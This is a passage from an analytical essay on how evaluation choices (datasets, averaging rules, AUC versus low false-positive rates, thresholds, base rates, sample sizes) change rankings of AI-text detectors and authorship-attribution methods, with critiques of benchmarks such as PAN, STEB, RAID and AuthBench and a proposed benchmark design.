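| PAN 2024 | 0.411 | 0.890 | 0.826 |

Fast-DetectGPT leads Binoculars by one point on M4 and by 48 points on PAN 2024, but trails it by eight on the GPT-2 texts. Without altering any texts, someone promoting Fast-DetectGPT in 2024 could have obtained any of these results by choosing which dataset to use.

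The table probably makes Binoculars look less stable than it is. Gritsai and colleagues ran it with a one-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the ones Binoculars' developers used, and a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. If Gritsai and colleagues averaged F1 over the two classes, its score of 0.333 on DAGPap22 may mean only that a bad threshold made Binoculars label every text the same way. Three of the four authors worked for Advacheck, a detection company. Such a company can benefit if free alternatives look unreliable, even though the authors were not proposing any of these detectors as a new method.

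*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares Binoculars with an openly available model from Pangram, another detection company. On RAID, a large public benchmark, the two detectors caught almost the same share of fully machine-written texts, 72.0% and 72.7%. On texts that people had written with a language model, the Pangram model caught 94% and Binoculars 34%, a gap of 60 points. The measured difference between the two detectors therefore depends on whether a dataset's builders include co-written texts.

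### Rivals that get less attention

Developers know their own method well and have usually spent months adjusting it, but they may know a rival method only from its published description. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) warns that giving the older methods less attention can make them look worse than they are, so even the ranking among the rivals may be wrong.

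The blog data are a likely example. BERT led by 44 points in the study by Fabien and colleagues, but by only 2.7 points when Tyo and colleagues compared it with a fuller n-gram program on 50 bloggers. The two groups may have chosen different bloggers. But BERT's score rose by only 15 points between the studies, while the n-gram score rose by 57, so most of the original lead probably came from the weakness of the first n-gram program.

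Riddell, Wang and Juola (2021), in *A Call for Clarity in Contemporary Authorship Attribution Evaluation*, call comparing two models on a new dataset "often uninformative", partly because an old method's poor result may simply come from a programming error made when someone rebuilt it. On the original data, comparing the rebuilt method's score with the published one would reveal the error.

A standard dataset doesn't solve this problem by itself. Riddell and colleagues give an example from research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. For five years, researchers reported improvements on the same standard set of film ratings. When others ran the older methods properly, those methods outperformed the new ones. Everyone had used the same data, so the apparent progress came from running the older methods badly.

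*DeBERTa-Sentinel* (Rehman and Islam, 2026) illustrates several of these problems. Rehman and Islam fine-tuned a DeBERTa detector and built a dataset for it, with 28,057 paraphrases that GPT-3.5, LLaMA and Claude generated from web texts. The detector has an F1 of 0.976 on this dataset. They compare this score with much lower ones for commercial detectors from earlier papers, including 0.40 to 0.75 for GPTZero. They state that they did not run the commercial detectors on their own data and that differences between datasets complicate the comparison, yet they conclude that their detector substantially outperforms the commercial ones.

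The dataset may also contain a formatting clue. An earlier team had cleaned the human texts by removing extra line breaks and converting special characters, such as curly quotation marks, to plain ones. Rehman and Islam left the LLaMA and Claude texts almost unchanged. They then trained a version of the detector without any Claude texts, and it caught 100% of Claude's paraphrases. Its overall accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 97.5% for the main detector on models it had trained on. They take this as evidence that the detector has learned general features of machine text. We would also expect this result if the detector had learned from the uncleaned LLaMA texts to look for special characters. Testing a classifier trained only on punctuation could distinguish the two explanations.

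### Results that nobody can check

A new dataset has no earlier scores, so other researchers have to check the comparison after publication, and in authorship research they often can't. Riddell and colleagues report that Potthast and colleagues examined 15 frequently cited attribution studies and could locate the original texts for only four and the code for none. Some standard collections also require permission to download.

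Checking a dataset can reveal problems that its builders missed, as when Dingfelder and Riess found chatbot phrases throughout DetectRL. Until someone checks, a flaw that favours the new method looks the same as a real advantage.

For a more direct check, Nießl and colleagues took two pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair proposing a new method for the same task. They reproduced the published results, then evaluated each method using the datasets, competing methods and performance measures from the other paper in its pair. One pair of methods groups cancer patients by molecular data, and the other finds genes whose activity differs between conditions. Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's test, mainly because of the datasets.

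The two cancer papers show how much reasonable choices can differ. Both teams used data from the same public cancer archive, but one used 34 datasets and three rival methods, while the other used ten datasets and nine rival methods. They had only one rival method in common, and they ran it with different settings.

Four methods are a small sample, and they come from biostatistics rather than text analysis. Nießl and colleagues could only use papers with working public code, which most of the papers they looked at lacked, so these four may have come from unusually careful teams. The researchers add that a method's performance may drop without any partiality, because its team knows it better than other people do or designed it for a different use.

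### Outside tests of developers' claims

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, although independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content. The FTC also alleged that Workado had not built or trained the underlying model, which students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-generated academic text. The training data consisted only of academic abstracts and text generated by ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025).

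Workado settled, so these remain allegations. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about accuracy without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. If the allegations are true, the students may still have built a good detector for academic text, and the mistake was to advertise it for blog posts and all other text.

Other companies' claims have held up better. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Both companies advertise false-positive rates below 1%. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were available. That agrees with the claims, though with 306 texts the true rate could be as high as 1%.

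Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some authors may have used a language model, so these flags are not confirmed errors. They are not evidence for or against the companies' claims.

Karr and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrite each abstract in two ways and write a third version from the article alone. The table shows the share of the older papers' machine versions each detector missed.

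| Machine version | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New abstract, written from the article | 2.6% | 15.7% | 13 points |
| Abstract rewritten with the article as context | 19.9% | 54.6% | 35 points |
| Abstract rewritten on its own | 35.6% | 62.4% | 27 points |

Pangram leads in every row, but its lead ranges from 13 to 35 points depending on what the auditors count as machine text. Outside testers have to make such choices too, and Karr and colleagues made theirs visible by reporting each version separately. They thank Pangram for the use of its software, but this doesn't suggest that the company influenced the results.

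*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found the same order when it compared seven detectors to choose one for research on how language models write. Pangram had an average accuracy of 0.982 and GPTZero 0.909, while Originality.ai and an open-source detector tied at 0.897. Controlling for text length did not change the order. Two groups with different texts and purposes both ranked Pangram above GPTZero, which is better evidence than either company's own tests.

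These results also cast doubt on the comparison in *DeBERTa-Sentinel*. If we combine the 306 older human abstracts with the 306 new machine ones, GPTZero's F1 is about 0.92, far above the 0.40 to 0.75 that Rehman and Islam took from earlier work. The texts are different and GPTZero has probably changed since then, and for both reasons a rival's old score should not be compared with a current score for one's own detector.

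### Why researchers still need new datasets

New datasets are still needed because language models change, and a detector's score on last year's models may be a poor guide to its score on this year's. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) tested six detectors in March 2025 on text by DeepSeek, a Chinese language model that was then new. Two of the six had extremely low accuracy, and one reached only about 60%. The best three were then tested on text from DeepSeek's reasoning mode and caught between 94% and 99.7% of it. An older dataset, with no DeepSeek text, could not have shown which detectors still worked and which needed an update.

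However, a new dataset may not cover new models. In 2026, Rehman and Islam used GPT-3.5 instead of more recent models, partly to allow a fair comparison with an earlier detector.

New languages need new data for the same reason. An English benchmark would not have revealed that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages, as *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports. The detector's AUC was 0.292, so reversing its ranking would have worked better.

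Test sets also become less reliable once they are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or because the texts have been copied into larger collections. Detectors that rely on word probabilities have another problem: if a language model saw a human test text during training, it may assign the text a high probability, which makes the text look machine-written. New human texts avoid this, but we can be confident that no chatbot helped write a text only if it dates from before 2022.

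### When a new dataset supports a fair claim

A new dataset can support some claims better than others. The Kazakh results are good evidence that people should not rely on those public detectors for Kazakh. This claim requires suitable texts and a correct run of each detector, but not a fair comparison between methods. If a detector trained on Kazakh then beats one trained on English, we learn that Kazakh training data help. To learn which method is better, someone would have to train both on the same Kazakh texts.

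In a fair comparison, developers train competing methods on the same new data as their own, as Kiefer and colleagues did with four established verification methods for German, and tune them a similar amount. Before running a competing method on the new data, they can check that their copy reproduces its published score on the old data. They can also test their own method on the dataset where the competing method did best, as in the exchange by Nießl and colleagues.

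Developers can remove much of the selection effect by fixing the rules for building the dataset before they run their own method, or by reporting every version they tried. In the example with ten versions, the average lead between two equal methods is zero, give or take about 0.6 points by chance. If readers see only the version with the largest lead, that lead must exceed about 5 points before two equal methods would have less than a 5% chance of producing it. For a version fixed in advance, the threshold is 3.3 points.

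The test set also has to be large enough to rank methods. Riddell and colleagues published five attribution tasks with fixed, freely available test sets, which solves the problem of missing data. In one task, 13 students each wrote one essay on a set topic. Logistic regression identified four of the 13 authors (31%) and a support vector machine identified three (23%). On the same students' essays on other topics, the support vector machine led by 46% to 38%. There are too few essays to rank the two methods, and Riddell and colleagues offer the scores only as reference points.

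## How the choice of measure and test procedure changes the ranking

Two detectors can swap ranks even when both process the same texts, because the ranking also depends on how the evaluator averages the results, how much of a long text each detector is given to read, and which errors the evaluator treats as most important.

### Averages with missing results

Tyo and colleagues ran several attribution methods on seven datasets. PPM, the compression method, could not handle the two largest, fan fiction and Gutenberg books, so they counted its accuracy on both as 0%.

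PPM's other scores were 69.4% on CCAT50, 62.3% on CMCC, 86.3% on the Guardian columns, 95.9% on IMDb62 and 72.2% on Blogs50. Dividing their sum by seven datasets gives an average of 55.1%, while dividing it by five gives 77.2%. BERT averages 76.8% on the same five datasets, but its low scores on fan fiction (23.8%) and books (59.1%) bring its average over all seven down to 66.7%.

| Averaging rule | N-grams | PPM | BERT |
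|---|---|---|---|
| Missing results count as 0% | 76.5% | 55.1% | 66.7% |
| Each method's completed datasets | 76.5% | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| The five datasets all three completed | 86.9% | 77.2% | 76.8% |

Each rule produces a different order. The second rule is the most misleading because it ranks PPM first, although n-grams beat it on all five datasets. PPM gains under this rule because it was not run on the two hardest tests. The first rule combines accuracy with the ability to handle large collections, which suits someone with thousands of candidate authors but not an investigator with 20 suspects.

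PPM and BERT are practically tied on the five datasets they share. PPM scores two to four points higher on three of them and about three points lower on the other two. To match BERT's average over all seven datasets, PPM would have needed to average 40.5% on the two where it has no score. BERT averaged 41.5% on those two.

The weight given to each kind of test can change which model ranks first, even when no results are missing. One of *STEB*'s two overall scores for style embeddings gives equal weight to six kinds of test, although clustering covers 53 datasets and retrieval only four. On this score, a version of LUAR comes first with 50.8, ahead of StyleDistance with 49.3. Without the four retrieval datasets, StyleDistance would lead by 49.3 to 45.5.

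The other score gives equal weight to how well a model recognises varieties of writing (such as genres, dialects and individual authors), captures linguistic features, and ignores content. StyleDistance comes first of 40 models with 56.1, and the same version of LUAR comes 14th with 43.6.

### Cutting or splitting long texts

Truncation keeps only the part of a text that fits within the neural model's token limit, often 512 tokens. At that limit, it discards about three quarters of a 2,000-token story. Chunking uses the whole text by splitting it at sentence boundaries into pieces that fit, computing an embedding for each piece, and averaging the embeddings.

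Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, introduced MSR, a style embedding trained on 36 languages. *STEB* repeated their multilingual verification test on Dutch, Greek and Spanish texts, using both procedures. These are the average AUCs:

| Embedding | Chunked | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 0.724 | 0.584 |
| CISR | 0.701 | 0.603 |
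| LUAR | 0.695 | 0.585 |
| MSR | 0.694 | 0.675 |
| mStyleDistance | 0.599 | 0.569 |

MSR leads by seven points when the texts are truncated but comes fourth when they are chunked. One likely reason is how the models split words into tokens. MSR is based on a network pre-trained on 100 languages, while the three embeddings above it in the table were trained on English. A model built for English tends to break foreign words into more pieces, so its 512 tokens cover less text. If a Greek word took two tokens in MSR and six in an English model, 512 tokens would cover 256 words in MSR and 85 in the English model.

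That may not be the whole explanation. In the two-curve model, chunking nearly triples StyleDistance's separation, from 0.30 to 0.84. Under the square-root rule, a gain that large would require about eight times as much text. MSR's separation rises only from 0.64 to 0.72 on the same documents. The documents' openings may already provide most of the information MSR can use, or averaging several embeddings may work less well for it. Cutting every text at the same number of words would help distinguish these explanations, because all the models would then process the same passage.

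### AUC and low false-positive rates

A detector with a higher AUC can still catch fewer machine texts than one with a lower AUC at the false-positive rate a school would accept. Suppose human texts have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on two detectors. On detector A, machine texts average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. On detector B, they average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 2, because some get extreme scores and others score much like human writing.

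If machine texts have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, then

AUC = Φ(m/√(1 + s²)),

and a threshold of z catches a share Φ((m − z)/s) of them. A's AUC is 0.92 and B's is 0.88, but their detection rates depend on the threshold:

| False-positive rate | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 40% |
| 1% | 37% | 55% |
| 5% | 64% | 68% |
| 20% | 88% | 81% |

If we plot the detection rates of A and B against their false-positive rates, the curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 8%. B has the higher detection rate below that point, and A has the higher rate above it. AUC weights every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% equally, so most of it comes from thresholds that nobody would use to accuse a student.

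*Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) reports a similar reversal on student essays. The study counted human essays as acceptable, even if a language model had polished or rewritten them, and essays generated from a task or summary as unacceptable. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable essays that a detector flags.

| Detector | AUC | Caught at 5% false positives |
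|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.901 | 55.4% |
| DetectGPT | 0.814 | 32.3% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.789 | 22.3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.771 | 38.8% |

RoBERTa ranks last by AUC but second by detection rate. If each detector's scores for human and AI text followed two bell curves of equal width, RoBERTa's AUC would correspond to a detection rate of 28%, and Ghostbuster's to 31%.

When only unaided human essays counted as acceptable, DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT had almost identical AUCs, 0.931 and 0.930. But at a 5% false positive rate, DetectGPT caught 61.5% of the other essays and Fast-DetectGPT caught 73.5%. The pattern is more extreme in *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of human texts and machine rewrites, where detectors with an AUC well above chance can catch almost nothing at a 1% false positive rate. *ARB* therefore uses the detection rate at that false positive rate as its main measure.

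A compromise is to keep the whole curve but give more weight to its useful end, where false-positive rates are low. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, proposed a weighted AUC in which the weight halves with every five-point rise in the false-positive rate. About half of the total weight then falls on rates below 5%. In the example above, B would lead A by about six points on this measure, instead of trailing by four on ordinary AUC.

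*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends choosing the measure to fit the use, with a low false-positive rate for detecting any AI involvement and AUC or F1 for finding texts that are largely machine-written. The advice to use AUC or F1 is doubtful if a student faces punishment for submitting such a text, because a false accusation is just as harmful in that case.

### Why thresholds don't carry over

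A detection rate "at 1% false positives" often depends on a threshold set using the human texts in the test itself, which guarantees the 1% false positive rate on that test. A teacher with one essay can't set a threshold this way. *AEyeDE* (2026) instead chooses thresholds on separate validation texts and keeps them fixed for the test. If the validation and test texts come from the same source, however, the result still doesn't show whether the threshold would work on texts from elsewhere.

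Suppose a threshold flags 1% of human news articles, and human essays score one standard deviation higher than those articles. The same threshold then flags 9% of the human essays. If machine-written essays also score one standard deviation higher than machine-written articles, the detector's AUC is the same for essays as for articles.

*Detecting the Machine* has an example of thresholds that fail on a new source. The table shows five detectors trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. ELECTRA is a network pre-trained to spot replaced words, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. The last column shows the accuracy that the two-curve model predicts from each AUC at the best threshold.

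| Detector | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Predicted best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 79.7% | 92% |
| ELECTRA | 0.960 | 84.9% | 89% |
| DistilBERT | 0.958 | 88.4% | 89% |
| BERT | 0.949 | 84.0% | 88% |
| DeBERTa | 0.876 | 57.3% | 79% |

RoBERTa has the highest AUC but only the fourth-highest accuracy. DistilBERT has the highest accuracy because its threshold happens to remain nearly right. RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave almost all the machine texts scores near 1, so nearly all their mistakes were false positives. Their accuracies imply that RoBERTa flagged about 41% of the human texts and DeBERTa about 85%.

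Choosing the best threshold after seeing the answers hides such failures and can make results on a small test look much better. In the same benchmark, the language model Llama 2 judged 30 ELI5 texts after reasoning about their style. Its accuracy was 73% at the fixed threshold and 87% at the best one, a difference of only four texts.

Ayoobi and colleagues also propose a measure of stability, which falls as a detector's false-positive rate varies between generators or kinds of text. But they choose a new best threshold for each condition. If all scores rise by the same amount on a new source, the threshold rises with them, so the false-positive rate and the measured stability stay the same. A user who kept the old threshold would get many more false positives.

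### How common machine-written texts are

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on how many of the texts are machine-written. Detector B catches 55% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. In a school where 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, it flags about 28 of those and about 10 of the 950 human essays, so about one in four flagged essays is human-written. If half of the essays were machine-written, fewer than one in 50 flagged essays would be human-written.

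Benchmarks differ greatly in the proportion of their texts that are machine-written. According to Ayoobi and colleagues, RAID has about 15,000 human texts and 509,000 machine texts, so 97% are machine-written. HC3 has 59,000 human texts and 27,000 machine texts, so 31% are machine-written. A program that labels every text as machine-written would be 97% accurate on RAID and 31% accurate on HC3.

The proportion of machine-written texts can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose one developer sets detector A's threshold for 20% false positives and another sets detector B's for 1%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of human and machine texts, A is more accurate, by 84% to 77%. In a school where 5% of essays are machine-written, B is more accurate, by 97% to 80%, but a detector that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate.

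AUC, detection rates and false-positive rates don't depend on the proportion of machine-written texts in the test set, provided that the texts of each type stay the same. A teacher can't use these measures to work out how likely a flagged essay is to be machine-written without also estimating how common machine-written essays are.

### How many human texts a low rate requires

A detector that makes no mistakes on a small set of human texts may still have a substantial false-positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false positives in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−np), so

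p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1% requires testing it on about 3,000 human texts if it makes no mistakes, or about 4,700 if it makes one. These figures assume that errors are independent, so a test with several texts by each writer may need many more.

The table applies this rule to four collections. The counts for the first three come from Ayoobi and colleagues, who also created the SHIELD benchmark. The last row is the essay collection of Gehring and Paaßen. The final column is calculated on the assumption that each collection has the same number of human texts from each of its genres or sources.

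| Collection | Human texts | Upper limit after no errors | Upper limit for one genre or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | 87,500 | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| RAID | 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.16% |
| MGTBench | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Student essays | 916 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The student essays are very unevenly divided. Only 75 come from PERSUADE, a collection of American school essays, so a detector that wrongly flagged none of them could still plausibly have a false-positive rate of up to 4%.

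Researchers don't always test detectors on all the human texts they have. In its tests on unfamiliar language models, *Detecting the Machine* reports that RoBERTa had a false-positive rate of 0.5% when it caught 95% of Llama 2's answers to HC3 questions. The benchmark had 4,621 human test texts for HC3, but the listed rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests each test used only 200. If so, the 0.5% represents a single misclassified text, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%.

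Small human samples also make rankings at a fixed false-positive rate unreliable. With 916 human texts, the nine highest-scoring ones determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. By chance, the true rate at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Detector A's detection rate would correspondingly range from 28% to 46%, even with unlimited machine texts. With 10,000 human texts, that range narrows to between 34% and 40%.

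## What a standard benchmark would have to control

Ten thousand human texts are enough to measure a detection rate precisely, but the result applies only to texts of the same length, genre and date. A standard benchmark would have to control each of these factors in one of three ways. It could hold the factor fixed across all texts. It could balance the factor, so that its values are equally common among human and machine texts, or among same-author and different-author pairs. Or it could vary the factor deliberately and report a score for each value.

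A benchmark can control a variable by fixing it at one value, balancing it across the authors or sources being compared, or varying it and reporting a score for each value. Fixing is easiest, but the score then doesn't show how a detector performs at other values. It suits formatting, which nobody wants a detector to rely on. Balancing suits topic, which differs from case to case but shouldn't reveal who or what wrote the text. Varying suits length, because users need to know how much the score drops on short texts.

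| Influence | Treatment | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | Vary | Score every program at several lengths, with the same lengths in both classes |
| Number of candidates | Vary | Draw random groups of 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 from one pool, with and without the true author |
| Known writing | Vary | Give programs several amounts per author, spread over several texts |
| Different writers | Fix | Take the same number of texts from each of many writers, and put no writer in both the public and the hidden part |
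| Topic | Balance | Make shared topics equally common in same-author and different-author pairs, and add a test with swapped topics |
| Genre | Balance and vary | Have every author write in every genre, and score each combination of training and test genre |
| Source formatting | Fix | Use one editor and one file conversion for all texts |
| Generator | Vary | Take equal numbers of texts from each model, score each separately, and keep some models for the hidden part |
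| Date | Fix, then renew | Collect human and machine texts in the same period, and replace some every year |
| Language | Fix | Compare only texts in the same language |

The dates of the texts affect how hard an authorship test is, because people's writing changes. It is easier to match a text to its author when the known writing is from a month earlier than when it is from ten years earlier. Wang cites the linguist Andrea Nini's definition of a person's language as a series of grammars, one for each period. In AI-text detection, if all the human texts are from before 2022 and the machine texts are from 2026, a detector can learn to tell them apart by looking for mentions of recent events.

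### PAN and software submission

PAN already has much of the organisation that a standard benchmark would need. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe et al., 2026) counts 82 shared tasks since 2007. In most current tasks, entrants submit a program instead of a list of answers. They package the program with everything it needs to run in a Docker container, and the organisers run it on a platform called TIRA. Entrants have made more than 1,100 submissions this way since 2012.

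If entrants submit programs for the organisers to run, the organisers can withhold the test texts so that entrants can't tune their programs on them. Each method also comes from people who want it to do well, which avoids careless reimplementations of competing methods. If the organisers keep the programs, they can run them again on next year's texts. If an unchanged program scores lower, the new texts are harder.

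One of the 2026 tasks lacks this protection. Entrants must determine whether a person or a model wrote a chain of reasoning, and they run their programs wherever they like and submit their answers. They can use very large models and commercial services, but the organizers have to give them the test texts.

PAN's results are hard to compare over time. Tyo and colleagues point out that each year's verification contest used a single dataset and that the measures varied. They also note that PAN left unanswered cases out of the AUC, so a program could raise its AUC by declining the hardest pairs. PAN replaced authorship verification with AI-text detection in 2024, so it has no current ranking of verification programs.

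According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), the contest's test set would include texts from new language models, but only in the same domain. This isolates the effect of a new generator but doesn't show how the detectors would do in another domain.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entrant's account of two tasks, reports that in the task on chains of reasoning, features typical of particular generators had separations above 1.5 in the training data but never occurred in texts from another domain. For the main AI-text task, which covers essays, news and fiction, the team therefore used only 44 features that can be measured in any genre.

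Another PAN task in 2025 was to classify texts by how much of the writing was human and how much was machine-generated. Bevendorff and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.65 among 21 detectors, compared with 0.48 for the best baseline. They compiled the task's texts, more than 500,000 in total, from several existing datasets. If some categories came mostly from one dataset, a detector could score well by recognising that dataset's formatting. Benchmark designers could check for this by training a classifier only on punctuation and spacing.

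### Valla and STEB

Valla, the benchmark by Tyo and colleagues, leaves researchers much less freedom to choose a convenient version of a dataset. It provides published training, validation and test splits, one rule for removing duplicates, and one measure per task. It also includes the swapped-topic test by Altakrori and colleagues. It limits the Amazon reviews to those by people with exactly ten, which fixes the number of texts per author.

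Valla's datasets still differ in several other ways at once. The average text has 63 words in the Amazon reviews and 66,350 in the Gutenberg books. A method that does better on the books may be good with long texts, with edited prose or with fiction, and the scores don't show which. Valla's test texts are also public, so developers can tune their programs on them.

*STEB* fixes the procedure for handling long texts, which matters because a different procedure can change how the models rank. For some verification tests, it also fixes the list of pairs, so that each same-author pair covers two topics. Of its 96 datasets, 58 concern the styles of individual authors, and many of these rank the models similarly. For one of its averages, *STEB* therefore groups datasets with similar rankings, averages within each group, and then averages the groups, so that near-copies of one test don't each count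 as a separate test.

*STEB* keeps each dataset's natural text lengths, so length still varies with genre. Two of its creators also helped develop embeddings it compares: Rafael Rivera Soto worked on LUAR, and Anna Wegmann worked on CISR. A version of LUAR leads on one of the two overall scores, with 50.82 to 50.75 for STAR, an embedding by another group. This isn't evidence of bias, and CISR scores lower than both. But many small design choices could reverse a lead of 0.07 points, so it would be better if someone without an embedding in the comparison made them.

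### RAID and later AI-text benchmarks

RAID, released in 2024, is one of the largest AI-text benchmarks. Eleven language models wrote about 97% of its texts, and the test labels are private. This makes RAID good for comparing detection rates between generators but less good for measuring low false-positive rates, which are measured on the human texts. Its generators range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector works on text from the models people use in late 2026.

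Later benchmarks improve on different parts of this design. SHIELD has nearly six times as many human texts. C-ReD has texts by the same nine models in each of its five Chinese domains, so a difference between domains can't come from using different models. LLMTrace matches the lengths of human and machine texts.

*Detecting the Machine* also matched lengths, but used only one generator for each of its two main collections. It limited the Mistral-7B answers to 150 tokens, so some may break off mid-sentence, which would let a detector identify them as machine-written.

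A benchmark needs an audit before release and a version number afterwards, as DetectRL shows. Dingfelder and Riess's search matched 20,325 of DetectRL's 56,000 machine entries (36%), although some matches may be false alarms. They knew of no earlier report of the problem, although the benchmark was becoming popular. They have published a cleaned version, and scores on it are not comparable with those on the original.

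### AuthBench

AuthBench, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026, is the broadest attempt at a standard benchmark for authorship. It has 428,150 documents by 153,825 authors in ten languages, 66 detailed genres and four length bands (1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 100, 101 to 500, and over 500). Huang and colleagues tested 47 neural models and three simpler baselines without training them on the task. The best retrieval model placed a text by the right author among its first five guesses 25.8% of the time. The best verifier had an AUC of 0.968.

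Much of the difference between the two figures may come from language. For verification, AuthBench compares each test text with every candidate text in the test set, whatever its language. If the test set has the same mix of languages as the whole collection, two random texts share a language only 13% of the time. Two texts by the same author will nearly always share one.

A program that only checked whether two texts were in the same language would have an AUC of about 0.93, by the formula used earlier for posts from the same subreddit. That is higher than the scores of 31 of the 50 systems.

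The results by language support this explanation. The table includes the equal error rate (lower is better), which is the error rate at the threshold where a program wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of pairs.

| Model | Right author in first five | Verification AUC | Equal error rate, English | Equal error rate, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 25.8% | 0.920 | 20.2% | 19.0% |
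| llama3.1-8b-instruct | 24.7% | 0.968 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| bge-m3 | 18.8% | 0.796 | 28.6% | 32.0% |
| gte-large | 17.5% | 0.889 | 26.3% | 3.7% |
| bert-base-uncased | 14.5% | 0.944 | 15.1% | 5.4% |

The embedding model gte-large appears to be seven times as accurate at verification in Hindi as in English, but Hindi makes up just 1.6% of the collection, so a model that can tell Hindi script from other scripts can reject almost every wrong candidate. At retrieval, where gte-large has to pick out the author among other Hindi texts, it succeeds only 13.9% of the time, compared with 21.6% in English.

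Mixed languages may also explain why different models do better at retrieval and at verification. Developers train multilingual embeddings such as bge-m3 to place texts with the same meaning close together in any language, which makes language a weaker clue. The English version of BERT, which has no such training, is worse than bge-m3 at retrieval but far better at verification. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that verification depends more on how well a model's scores are calibrated across pairs. Both explanations could be partly right.

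If the best verifier separated all mixed-language pairs perfectly, it could reach its overall AUC of 0.968 with an AUC of only 0.76 on different-author pairs in the same language. Its AUC on those same-language pairs is probably higher, since it is unlikely to be perfect on the mixed-language ones. Anyone with the data could measure this by scoring only same-language pairs.

A second problem is that AuthBench may match texts cut from the same work. It splits long documents into pieces, and the description of the procedure includes no rule against matching two pieces of one document. One source had 53 Hindi stories but supplied 213 documents, so AuthBench must contain several pieces of the same story. Those stories are a tiny part of the benchmark, but book collections and Wikisource, a library of historical texts, supply 31% of all documents. Only 1.7% of all documents exceed 500 tokens,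 so nearly all the texts from books must be extracts.

For an author with only one book in the collection, every correct match is between two parts of that book. The two parts can share characters, places and scanning errors. The best retrieval score is 53.8% for literature and 23.6% for social media. Matches within the same book may explain some of this gap, though the literary extracts may also be longer. Labelling each extract with its original work would let the organisers exclude these matches.

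AuthBench covers many genres, but it can't measure how well a program recognises the same person across genres. It identifies each author by username and source, so a person who writes on two websites counts as two authors. Nearly all correct matches are therefore between texts from the same source, while most wrong candidates come from other sources. News headlines make up 17% of the documents, and for some of them the "author" is a publisher rather than a person.

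The number of realistic candidates also varies between genres. The best model finds the right author of a research abstract 83.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute high scores like this to more regular writing. But research abstracts are 0.4% of the collection, which implies fewer than 200 candidates in the test set, compared with nearly 9,000 for social media. A model that recognises a text as a research abstract therefore has far fewer authors to choose from.

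AuthBench covers many writers but averages only 2.8 documents per author, so it is poorly suited to testing methods that need a lot of known writing. It makes the shortage worse by splitting documents, rather than authors, between the training and test sets. Someone with three texts will often have only one in the test set, with nothing to match it. The scores for film and book reviews are all multiples of 1/57, which suggests that only 57 reviews had a possible match. If so, the leading model found five of them and the runner-up four.

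### A specification

A better benchmark would start with people who each write about several topics in several genres. Wang recommends three designs for separating authors from their circumstances: the same authors in different genres, different authors in one conversation, and different authors writing the same content. One collection could include the first and third designs and come close to the second.

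A standard benchmark could have 1,000 writers in ten groups of 100. Each group gets three topics, and each member writes an opinion column, a letter and a story on every topic, for nine texts per person. At 800 words or more per text, that makes 9,000 texts and at least 7.2 million words. For one of the three topics, everyone in a group retells the same set of facts, which holds the content constant as well as the topic.

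Each writer's nine texts form 36 pairs. Nine of these pairs share a topic, nine share a genre and 18 share neither. If the organisers choose different-author pairs from the same group in the same proportions, a program that recognises only topic or genre will do no better than guessing. For attribution, the known writing should share neither topic nor genre with the disputed text. Lists of up to 100 candidates can come from one group, so that all candidates have written about the same topics. Longer lists have to combine groups, so the organisers should assign topics to groups at random.

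The benchmark would test detectors on texts cut to about 50, 200 and 800 words, with each cut made at the nearest sentence end. It would also include short messages by the same people, to check whether shortened texts are a good substitute for naturally short ones.

The same texts can serve as the human class in AI-text detection. Participants would write in supervised sessions, without a chatbot, in the same simple editor. Twelve language models would get the same 90 assignments (30 topics in three genres) and write ten texts for each. Their output would pass through the same editor and file conversion. Four of the models should be absent from the public training data.

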